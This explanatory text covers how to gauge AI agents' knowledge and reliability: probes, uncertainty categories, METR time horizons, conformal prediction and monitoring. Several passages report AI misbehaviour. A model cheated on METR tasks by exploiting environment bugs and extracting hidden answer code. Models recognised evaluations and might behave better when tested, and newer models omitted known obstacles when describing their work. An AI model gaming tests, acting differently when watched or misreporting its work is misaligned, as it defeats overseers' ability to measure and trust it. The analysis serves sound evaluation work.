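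Near-perfect performance on every goal up to depth 101 is a very strong assumption. The proof needs less, since one either-or goal for each value of k is enough to find one probability. But these goals are complex when written out, because "at most 25 successes in 50" covers more than 600 trillion sequences of results.

Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. Suppose p is the probability of success, and a perfect agent would rather bet on three successes in a row than on two failures in a row. Then p³ is at least (1 − p)², so p is at least 0.57. If the agent would also rather bet on one failure than on two successes in a row, then 1 − p is at least p², so p is at most 0.62, and the two choices together narrow p to a range of 0.05.

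Richens and colleagues also tested agents that don't meet their requirement. They built a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on increasing amounts of data. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny and fully observable. A real plant also has irreversible actions, which the theorem doesn't cover because the agent has to be able to return to the same state and try again.

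Even a perfect score would not show that the agent uses a model. An agent could be just a table with two entries, "for k below 25, press B" and "for k of 25 or more, press A". Anyone can read the probability 0.5 from this table, but nothing in it predicts what the command will do. A person who had worked out the probability could use it to calculate whether to replace the pump, but the table has no entry for that decision. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They claim that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it.

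The transition probabilities also leave out some knowledge about causes. An agent may know exactly how each command changes a motor's temperature and noise without knowing whether the heat causes the noise or friction causes both. It can pursue any goal in that plant without this knowledge. But if an engineer fits a cooling fan, the agent may not be able to predict what will happen to the noise.

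### Knowledge that doesn't reach the action

An agent can also know more than its choices reveal. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for such knowledge in the internal activity of three language models. In one task, an agent crossed a five-by-five grid while seeing only the four adjacent cells. In the other, it searched a simulated shop for a product matching a description. The agents did poorly at both. On the grid they reached the goal in 13% to 58% of runs, and many went back and forth between the same cells.

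Luo and colleagues then trained a *linear probe*, a formula that adds up the numbers inside the network with fixed weights, to estimate how good each available action was. On the grid, they measured this by the length of the shortest remaining path on the part of the map the agent had seen. In the shop, they let the model continue 40 times from each product and averaged the final rewards. The table compares the probe with the agent's own choice in the same situations:

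| Task and model | Agent chose the better action (%) | Probe picked the better action (%) | Probe right, agent wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 97.9 | 58.3 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3 | 99.7 | 37.5 |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.2 | 98.2 | 34.2 |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 84.3 | 43.9 |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 55.2 | 82.3 | 39.8 |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 49.9 | 80.2 | 39.8 |

The researchers trained the probe on the right answers, so it may have worked out part of the answer itself. Its results therefore don't establish that the models knew the better action and ignored it. Richens and colleagues raise the same doubt about probes in general, since it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, in the probe or in the two together. Luo and colleagues partly answer this doubt by showing that the probe still ranked the moves correctly when the agent had to go around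 an obstacle and a simple measure of distance gave the wrong answer.

They also tried to make the models act on this information. Pushing the internal activity in the direction the probe reads had little or no consistent effect. The models may not use the information, or the probe may have found a pattern that was irrelevant to their decisions. It worked better to measure how the activity normally differs between better and worse options, then add that difference while the model was choosing. On 100 new maps, success rose from 14% to 30% for the smallest model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for the larger Qwen model. Average rewards in the shop also rose for all three.

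Some of the improvement on the grid may have come from the researchers replacing any move into a known obstacle with the best valid move according to the probe. With 100 maps, the two smaller gains could also be due to chance. The models are fairly small open ones from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not apply to stronger models. Still, the same gap appeared in the cup games, where agents often answered while their own written lists contained several possibilities.

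The method of Richens and colleagues would therefore underestimate what these models have learned. An agent that has learned the odds but plans badly will make poor bets, so the odds inferred from its bets will be wrong. To find out what such an agent has learned, an engineer has to examine its internal activity as well as its choices, though its choices are better evidence of what it will do.

### Which doubts can an agent remove?

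An agent also has to know when to stop and find out more. This would be easier if it could distinguish its aleatoric uncertainty, which nothing can reduce, from its epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge can reduce. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that this division doesn't work for language-model agents that talk to people.

Part of their case is that researchers don't agree on what the words mean. A common method measures uncertainty by entropy, in bits, where the toss of a fair coin has 1 bit. It divides the total into two parts:

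total entropy = average entropy under each plausible model + disagreement between the models.

The average counts as aleatoric and the disagreement as epistemic. Consider three agents that all give the next pump a 50% chance of being faulty:

| What the agent believes about the fault rate | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely | 0.72 | 0.28 |
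| It is either 0% or 100%, with equal probability | 0 | 1 |

By this measure, the agent in the last row has the most epistemic uncertainty possible. But other researchers measure it by how many models remain plausible. By their definition, this agent has almost none, because it has ruled out all but two rates, and the agent in the middle row has the most. A third group measures how far a case is from the training data, which can't be determined from the table.

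"Irreducible" is just as unclear. If an engineer fits a straight line to failures that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data she collects. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others call it epistemic because a curve could. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which common estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the two estimates often carried nearly the same information.

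Conversation makes the problem worse. Suppose a user asks, "Can I run pump 4?", and the company has a pump 4 at each of two sites. No agent could tell from those words alone which pump the user means, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the agent can ask, which makes the uncertainty epistemic. If the user doesn't know either, it becomes aleatoric again, at least until the agent thinks of another question. Following earlier work in engineering, Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the label depends on which uncertainties someone has decided to try to reduce.

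They propose three lines of research in place of the division. The first is to measure *underspecification*, meaning uncertainty about which task the user has in mind or about details the user left out. The second is *interactive learning*, in which the agent chooses questions that help with the present request without asking so many that the user gives up. The third is to report the remaining uncertainty in words, including which answers are still possible, why the agent can't decide between them and what would settle it. They accept that a number is better when another program has to act on the result.

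The pump example shows why underspecification matters. Suppose two pumps are called pump 4, and the user is equally likely to mean either. The agent knows that one has a 2% chance of being faulty and the other a 40% chance. If it doesn't ask which pump the user means, the average chance of a fault is 21%, and it should recommend replacement, which is worth 2. If it asks, it can recommend running the first pump, which is worth 8.8, or replacing the second, which is worth 2. The average is then 5.4, so asking adds 3.4 even though the answer contains no new information about either pump.

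### Five sources of uncertainty

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, keep the two old categories and add three for agents that use tools and work over many steps. They base their classification on 120 papers and match each source of uncertainty to a response:

| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | An instruction with several valid readings | Ask the user |
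| Epistemic | A missing or outdated fact | Look it up, or leave the decision to somebody else |
| Tools and environment | Search results that contradict each other | Check again or use another source |
| Accumulated over steps | An early misreading that affects later work | Make a new plan or go back |
| Other agents | Agents that agree because they share the same error | Weigh their claims and keep dissenting views |

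The first row lists an ambiguous instruction as irreducible uncertainty, but the recommended response is a question that would reduce it. Kirchhof and colleagues criticize this kind of contradiction. Lin and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with tools, since an unreliable answer looks like noise until the agent repeats the query.

Accumulated uncertainty needs its own row because an agent can correctly estimate its chance of success at each step but still misjudge it for the whole task. If it is 99% confident in each of 50 steps and multiplies these probabilities, it will expect to complete the task 61% of the time. That is correct if the steps fail independently. But if they all depend on the same fact, such as whether the agent has the right manual, they succeed or fail together and the true figure is 99%. Lin and colleagues prove that the estimate can be too high or too low, so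 an agent can't determine its confidence in the task from its confidence in the separate steps alone.

They also tested agents built on four models, on tasks of up to 50 steps, comparing the confidence the agents stated during a task with how often they eventually succeeded. Stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. The agents were sometimes overconfident late in a task, but this did not show when the researchers combined results from all stages. For example, if "80% sure" means a 90% success rate early on and 70% later, the average can be 80%, which looks perfect even though the agent is overconfident near the end.

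### The case for keeping the distinction

An agent can't decide what to do next from a single confidence score. If it is 50% sure which pump to restart, it may have an ambiguous instruction or an out-of-date plan of the site. It should ask the user if the instruction is ambiguous and look up the current plan if its own is out of date. Lin and colleagues defend the distinction between these kinds of uncertainty on these grounds. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the distinction still has uses, especially in choosing training data, as long as researchers define each term precisely.

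But the distinction is hard to measure in a language model. The method in the entropy table compares the predictions of many plausible models, and a company usually runs only one. With no other predictions to compare, the method counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even when the model lacks a fact. Researchers use substitutes, such as several slightly different versions of the same model. Lin and colleagues also cite work in which small probes of a model's internal activity could separate questions nobody can answer from questions a larger model could answer. This suggests the network contains some information about the difference, even if its stated confidence doesn't reflect it.

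Kirchhof and colleagues' objections are strongest against methods that attach two fixed numbers to an answer. They are weaker if "reducible" always means reducible by some particular action, such as asking the user, opening the casing or running another trial. An agent can then judge whether that action is worth taking, as it does with a pump test.

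## Is a measured success rate the same as known odds?

Suppose a plant is considering an AI system that reads pump alarms and decides whether to shut a pump down. Nobody can explain how the system reaches its decisions or what makes it go wrong, but engineers have tested it thousands of times and counted its errors. A failure is then a *statistically known outcome*, meaning engineers estimate its probability from past trials without a model of how it arises.

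The engineers' knowledge falls between "known" and "unknown". They know far more than someone who has never seen the system work, but they can't calculate how it will handle an alarm unlike those in the tests. Knight would have called their figure a statistical probability. On the scale that Alnazer and colleagues apply to planning, the plant is choosing under risk only if more trials would eventually reveal the true odds. If more trials would reveal only part of the answer, the probabilities express beliefs, not the frequencies of repeated trials.

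The plant can treat the choice as one under risk only if it assumes that the next alarm comes from the same source as the tested ones, as if the tests had been drawn at random from all the alarms. Even if that is true, the number of trials limits how accurately the plant can estimate the odds.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the system had no failures in 1,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. For n trials without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so the engineers would need about three million such trials to bring it down to one in a million.

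Whether 0.3% is low enough depends on what is at stake. If a correct decision saves the plant 1 and a wrong one costs it 500, each decision is worth

(1 − p) − 500p = 1 − 501p,

which is positive only if p is below about 0.2%. At the observed rate of zero, the system is worth 1 per alarm. With a uniform prior, the estimated failure rate is 1/1,002, and the system is worth 0.5. At the upper limit of 0.3%, it loses 0.5. The engineers would need 1,500 clean trials to bring the limit below the break-even rate.

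Repeating a test does not always count as a new trial. If the 1,000 trials were ten alarms tested 100 times each, and the system always gives the same answer to the same alarm, the engineers have only ten separate results. They can then rule out only failure rates above 26%.

The same arithmetic applies to a record of successes. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 of its attempts. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still succeed in all 12 attempts about once in 20 sets. The difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to the people defending such networks, because one success shows that the attack is possible, but it would matter a great deal to anyone relying on the model to finish a job. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai,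 2026) also distinguishes between showing that a system can do something and showing how often it will.

### From single steps to whole jobs

Tests may measure the success rate of single steps when the user needs the whole job to succeed. If a job has 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that all 100 succeed is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
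|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A clean record of 1,000 steps is therefore weak evidence about long jobs. It is consistent with a failure rate of 0.3% per step, at which 26% of 100-step jobs would fail. But an agent may be able to recover from some errors. If it notices and repairs nine errors in ten, a reliability of 99% per step is effectively 99.9%, and 90% of 100-step jobs succeed.

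These figures change if errors cluster. Suppose nine jobs in ten never go wrong, while in the tenth each step fails 10% of the time. The average reliability per step is still 99%, but now 90% of jobs finish without an error instead of 37%, because the same number of errors is concentrated in the hard jobs, which have about ten each. The engineers therefore have to test whole jobs to learn how often the system completes one without an error.

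Correlation helps in this example but does harm when one system is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Two independent checkers that each miss 1% of faults will both miss one fault in 10,000. If they learned from similar data and the second misses half the faults that the first misses, both will miss one in 200.

### Averages over unlike tasks

A success rate is an average over a class of cases that someone has to choose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a separate breakdown by kind of work, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the software that runs finished models.

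A team that gives the agents equal amounts of monitoring and coding of this kind would see them succeed 52% of the time. With nine coding tasks for every monitoring task, the figure would be 30%. In general, if r_k is the success rate on tasks of kind k and v_k is the share of such tasks in the tests,

measured success rate = Σ v_k r_k.

A user whose work contains these tasks in different shares will get a different average, even if every r_k stays the same.

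Reporting each kind separately helps, but it leaves fewer trials in each class. If the 1,000 clean trials of the alarm system were split equally among 20 kinds of alarm, each kind had only 50 trials, and a clean record over 50 trials is consistent with a failure rate as high as 5.8%. Some of the kinds that matter most may not have come up.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of this sort come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each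 task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can be left to work alone.

In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. Ramez Naam gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Someone who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time, rather than 50%, would therefore have to keep to tasks at most a quarter as long.

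If the two horizons are exactly 16 and 4 hours, METR's type of curve implies that the odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length, which puts the 99% horizon at about 10 minutes. If the 50% horizon is really 32 hours, the curve is flatter, and the 99% horizon drops to about 2 minutes. These figures only illustrate how unstable the extrapolation is. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. The shape of the curve is also doubtful for tasks this short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty for the AI hardly increases as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes.

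A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time on average, but its odds on individual tasks of that length can be far from even. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first set of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying after a failure therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests. If every task had even odds, five attempts would bring at least one success 97% of the time. With METR's mixture, assuming even odds on the tasks with mixed results, the figure falls to 66%.

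The estimates have also become less precise as models have improved. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that there are few tasks of the longest kind and that the times humans need for them are more often guesses. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimates also depend on which tasks are included. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

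With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mostly on what counted as a success. METR (2026) found that the model often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbade. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
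| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The third estimate lies far outside the first interval because a confidence interval allows for chance in the results but not for disagreement about how to score them. More trials wouldn't settle that disagreement, since the right score depends on the decision. A plant operator who needs a pump repaired should count a faked repair as a failure, but someone who wants to know whether the model could break out of a secure computer may treat the same exploit as evidence of skill.

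METR has since turned to other kinds of evidence. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten working days. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported further results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a program can check the answer. But when the models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, although Opus 5.5 came close to the standard.

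Success in real work seems to lag further behind. Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes for tasks inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, and finds that horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and someone who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark horizons would be three or four times as long. Naam's comparison is rough, however, because he inferred the benchmark horizons from a general capability index and adjusted OpenAI's figure himself.

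### What changes after the tests

Even an accurate rate can go out of date. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October, but better agents may not explain the whole increase. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, OpenAI warned that employees may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, raising the share of monitoring tasks from 20% to 50% lifts the average from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. The average would fall if staff delegated harder tasks as they came to trust the agents.

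The system can change as well. Zhu and Cai treat a test result as a property of the model together with its software, its working environment and the person delegating the work. A plant that updates the model or gives it a new tool has changed the system it tested. METR also believes that the instructions in a test can affect how often a model cheats.

Sometimes an opponent chooses the next case. If one alarm signal in 10,000 fools the system, random testing gives a failure rate of 0.01%. A saboteur who discovers that signal can send it every time, and the failure rate is then 100%.

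A change caused by the test itself is the hardest to detect. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did.

Suppose the alarm system recognises 99% of tests and never fails when it does, but otherwise fails 5% of the time. It then fails 0.05% of tests, so 1,000 tests have a 61% chance of finding no failure. The engineers would then conclude that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, when in real use it is 5%. Further testing of the same kind would make them more confident in that conclusion.

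This is an extreme case, and a model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it. Still, METR writes that it could become *more* concerned if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's ability to find and report bad behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol was reassuring partly because the behaviour was so easy to see.

### When frequencies are enough

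People can still rely on a success rate without knowing the mechanism behind it. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still haven't fully explained how these drugs cause unconsciousness. Motor insurers rely on accident rates without modelling each crash. The plant has no theory of how its human operators make mistakes either, so it would be odd to refuse an AI system only because the plant has no such theory for the AI.

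But insurers and doctors have arranged their work so that frequencies are a good guide. An insurer has many customers, and each claim is small compared with its funds. It reviews its prices regularly and usually excludes war, which could bring thousands of claims at once. In a drug trial, researchers assign patients to treatments at random, so that any difference between the groups comes from the treatment or chance. The drug stays chemically the same after approval, and doctors keep reporting side effects. They need to, because a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in a trial of 3,000.

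A learned system can meet similar conditions. The plant might use one fixed version on the same pumps used in the tests, and engineers might discover its errors within a day and be able to tolerate them. The conditions are harder to meet if 1,000 plants use the same system. If each plant has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure every year, about ten will fail in a typical year, and very rarely more than 20. If the failures all come from one shared defect, there may be none for decades and then 1,000 in one year. The average is the same, but an insurer that could easily pay for ten failures a year might go bankrupt if 1,000 plants failed at once.

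Knowing the mechanism also helps predict failures under new conditions. An engineer who knows that heat cracks the seals can predict trouble before the plant starts to pump hot water, but couldn't do so from only a failure rate measured in cold water.

### Intervals, conformal prediction and rare failures

The simplest improvement is to report an interval. If the alarm system failed twice in 1,000 trials, its measured rate is 0.2%, almost exactly the break-even rate. The 95% interval runs from 0.02% to 0.72%, so the manager can see that the trials haven't settled whether the true rate is above or below break-even. But the interval accounts only for the limited number of trials, and it would be just as narrow if the tests contained the wrong kinds of alarm.

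*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), attaches a margin of error to individual predictions. Suppose a system predicts how many days a pump will run before it needs a new seal. The engineers compare its predictions with how long 99 pumps outside its training data actually ran, and rank the errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 12 days, they report the next prediction as plus or minus 12 days. Provided the next pump comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with n past cases and an allowed error rate of α, the engineers use the error in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

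The method doesn't require knowing how the system makes its predictions, so it suits a statistically known outcome very well. For a yes-or-no decision it may return both answers, and the system can then pass the case to a person. But the 90% is an average over all pumps. If four pumps in five move clean water and the margins are right for 97.5% of those, the average is still 90% when the margins are right for only 60% of the pumps that move seawater. Ranking the two groups separately would correct this if there were enough seawater pumps. A 99.9% guarantee also requires at least 999 past cases. The method depends on the same shuffling assumption as the simple success rate.

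Researchers have tried to predict failures too rare to appear in tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a particular harmful output, even when that probability was tiny. They found that the highest probability in a set of prompts grows predictably with the size of the set. In a simplified example, the worst of 100 prompts might produce the output once in a million answers, and the worst of 1,000 prompts once in 100,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 prompts would produce it once in 1,000.

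Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as the researchers had tested. They extend much further than the 3/n rule, which ignores how close each clean trial came to failure. But the future prompts have to resemble the tested ones, and the researchers have to know which harmful output to look for.

### Monitoring and worst-case rules

After release, the plant can keep counting failures. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the engineers investigate whenever they find four or more failures in 1,000 decisions. Without the update, they would investigate needlessly in 2% of batches. With it, they would notice the problem in the first batch 73% of the time, but that batch would contain an average of five failures, which would cost the plant 2,500 in total. Monitoring therefore suits only failures that the plant can survive, because it detects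 a problem after failures have occurred.

Measuring a success rate also requires somebody to find the failures. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's report that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. Zhu and Cai recommend checking the actual result against the user's request instead of asking the model whether it succeeded.

A more cautious plant could use a worst-case rule, which assumes the highest failure rate that the tests allow. After 1,000 clean trials that rate is 0.3%, at which each decision loses 0.5, so the plant would not use the system, but after 1,500 it would. The rule works badly when the class is so broad that the range of possible rates is wide. Suppose a completed research task gains 10 and a failed one loses 5 in wasted checking, so an agent with success rate s is worth 15s − 5 per task. If a team knows only that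 its success rate is between 25% and 79%, the worst case is a loss of 1.25 per task, and it won't use the agent. If it separates the two kinds of work, it can use the agent for monitoring, gain 6.85 on each task and leave the coding to people.

The worst case should also be compared with the error rate of the plant's operators. The figures for the alarm system are calculated as if the operators never make mistakes. If their long record shows that they misjudge 0.4% of alarms, and their mistakes do just as much harm, a system with a failure rate of 0.3% is an improvement. But that holds only if 0.3% is the worst case. If earlier systems failed three times as often in use as in tests, the plant should allow for 0.9%, and the operators look better again.

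The plant can narrow this gap by running the system alongside its operators for a while, recording its decisions but not letting it shut anything down. These trials use the plant's own alarms in their real proportions, and the system has fewer clues that anyone is testing it. At 50 alarms a day, 1,500 trials would take a month.
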